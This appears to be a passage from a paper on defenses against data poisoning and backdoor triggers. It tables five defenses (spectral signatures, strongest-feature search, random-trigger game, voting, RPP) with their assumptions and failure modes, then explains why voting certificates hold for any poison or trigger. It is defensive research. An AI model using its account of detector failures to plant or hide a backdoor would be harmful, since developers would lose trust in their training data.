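| Spectral Signatures | Poison | Its features lie far from the clean ones | Poison stays in the data |
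| Strongest-feature search | Trigger | No natural feature is as strong | The defender may remove natural examples instead |
| Random-trigger game | Trigger and function class | The attacker can't choose the trigger, and the change is rare for the class | The defender may do no better than guessing |
| Voting | Learner | Small parts of the data are enough for accurate networks | Certificates are small, and accuracy falls |
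| RPP | Trigger and learner | The model has learned a trigger that withstands noise | Poison stays in the data |

Unlike the other methods, voting gives a certificate that is valid for any clean data, any poison and any trigger. The assumption about the learner affects only the certificate's size. A developer can see when this assumption fails, because the margins are small and accuracy on trusted test images is low. A detector whose assumption fails may instead report that the data look clean.
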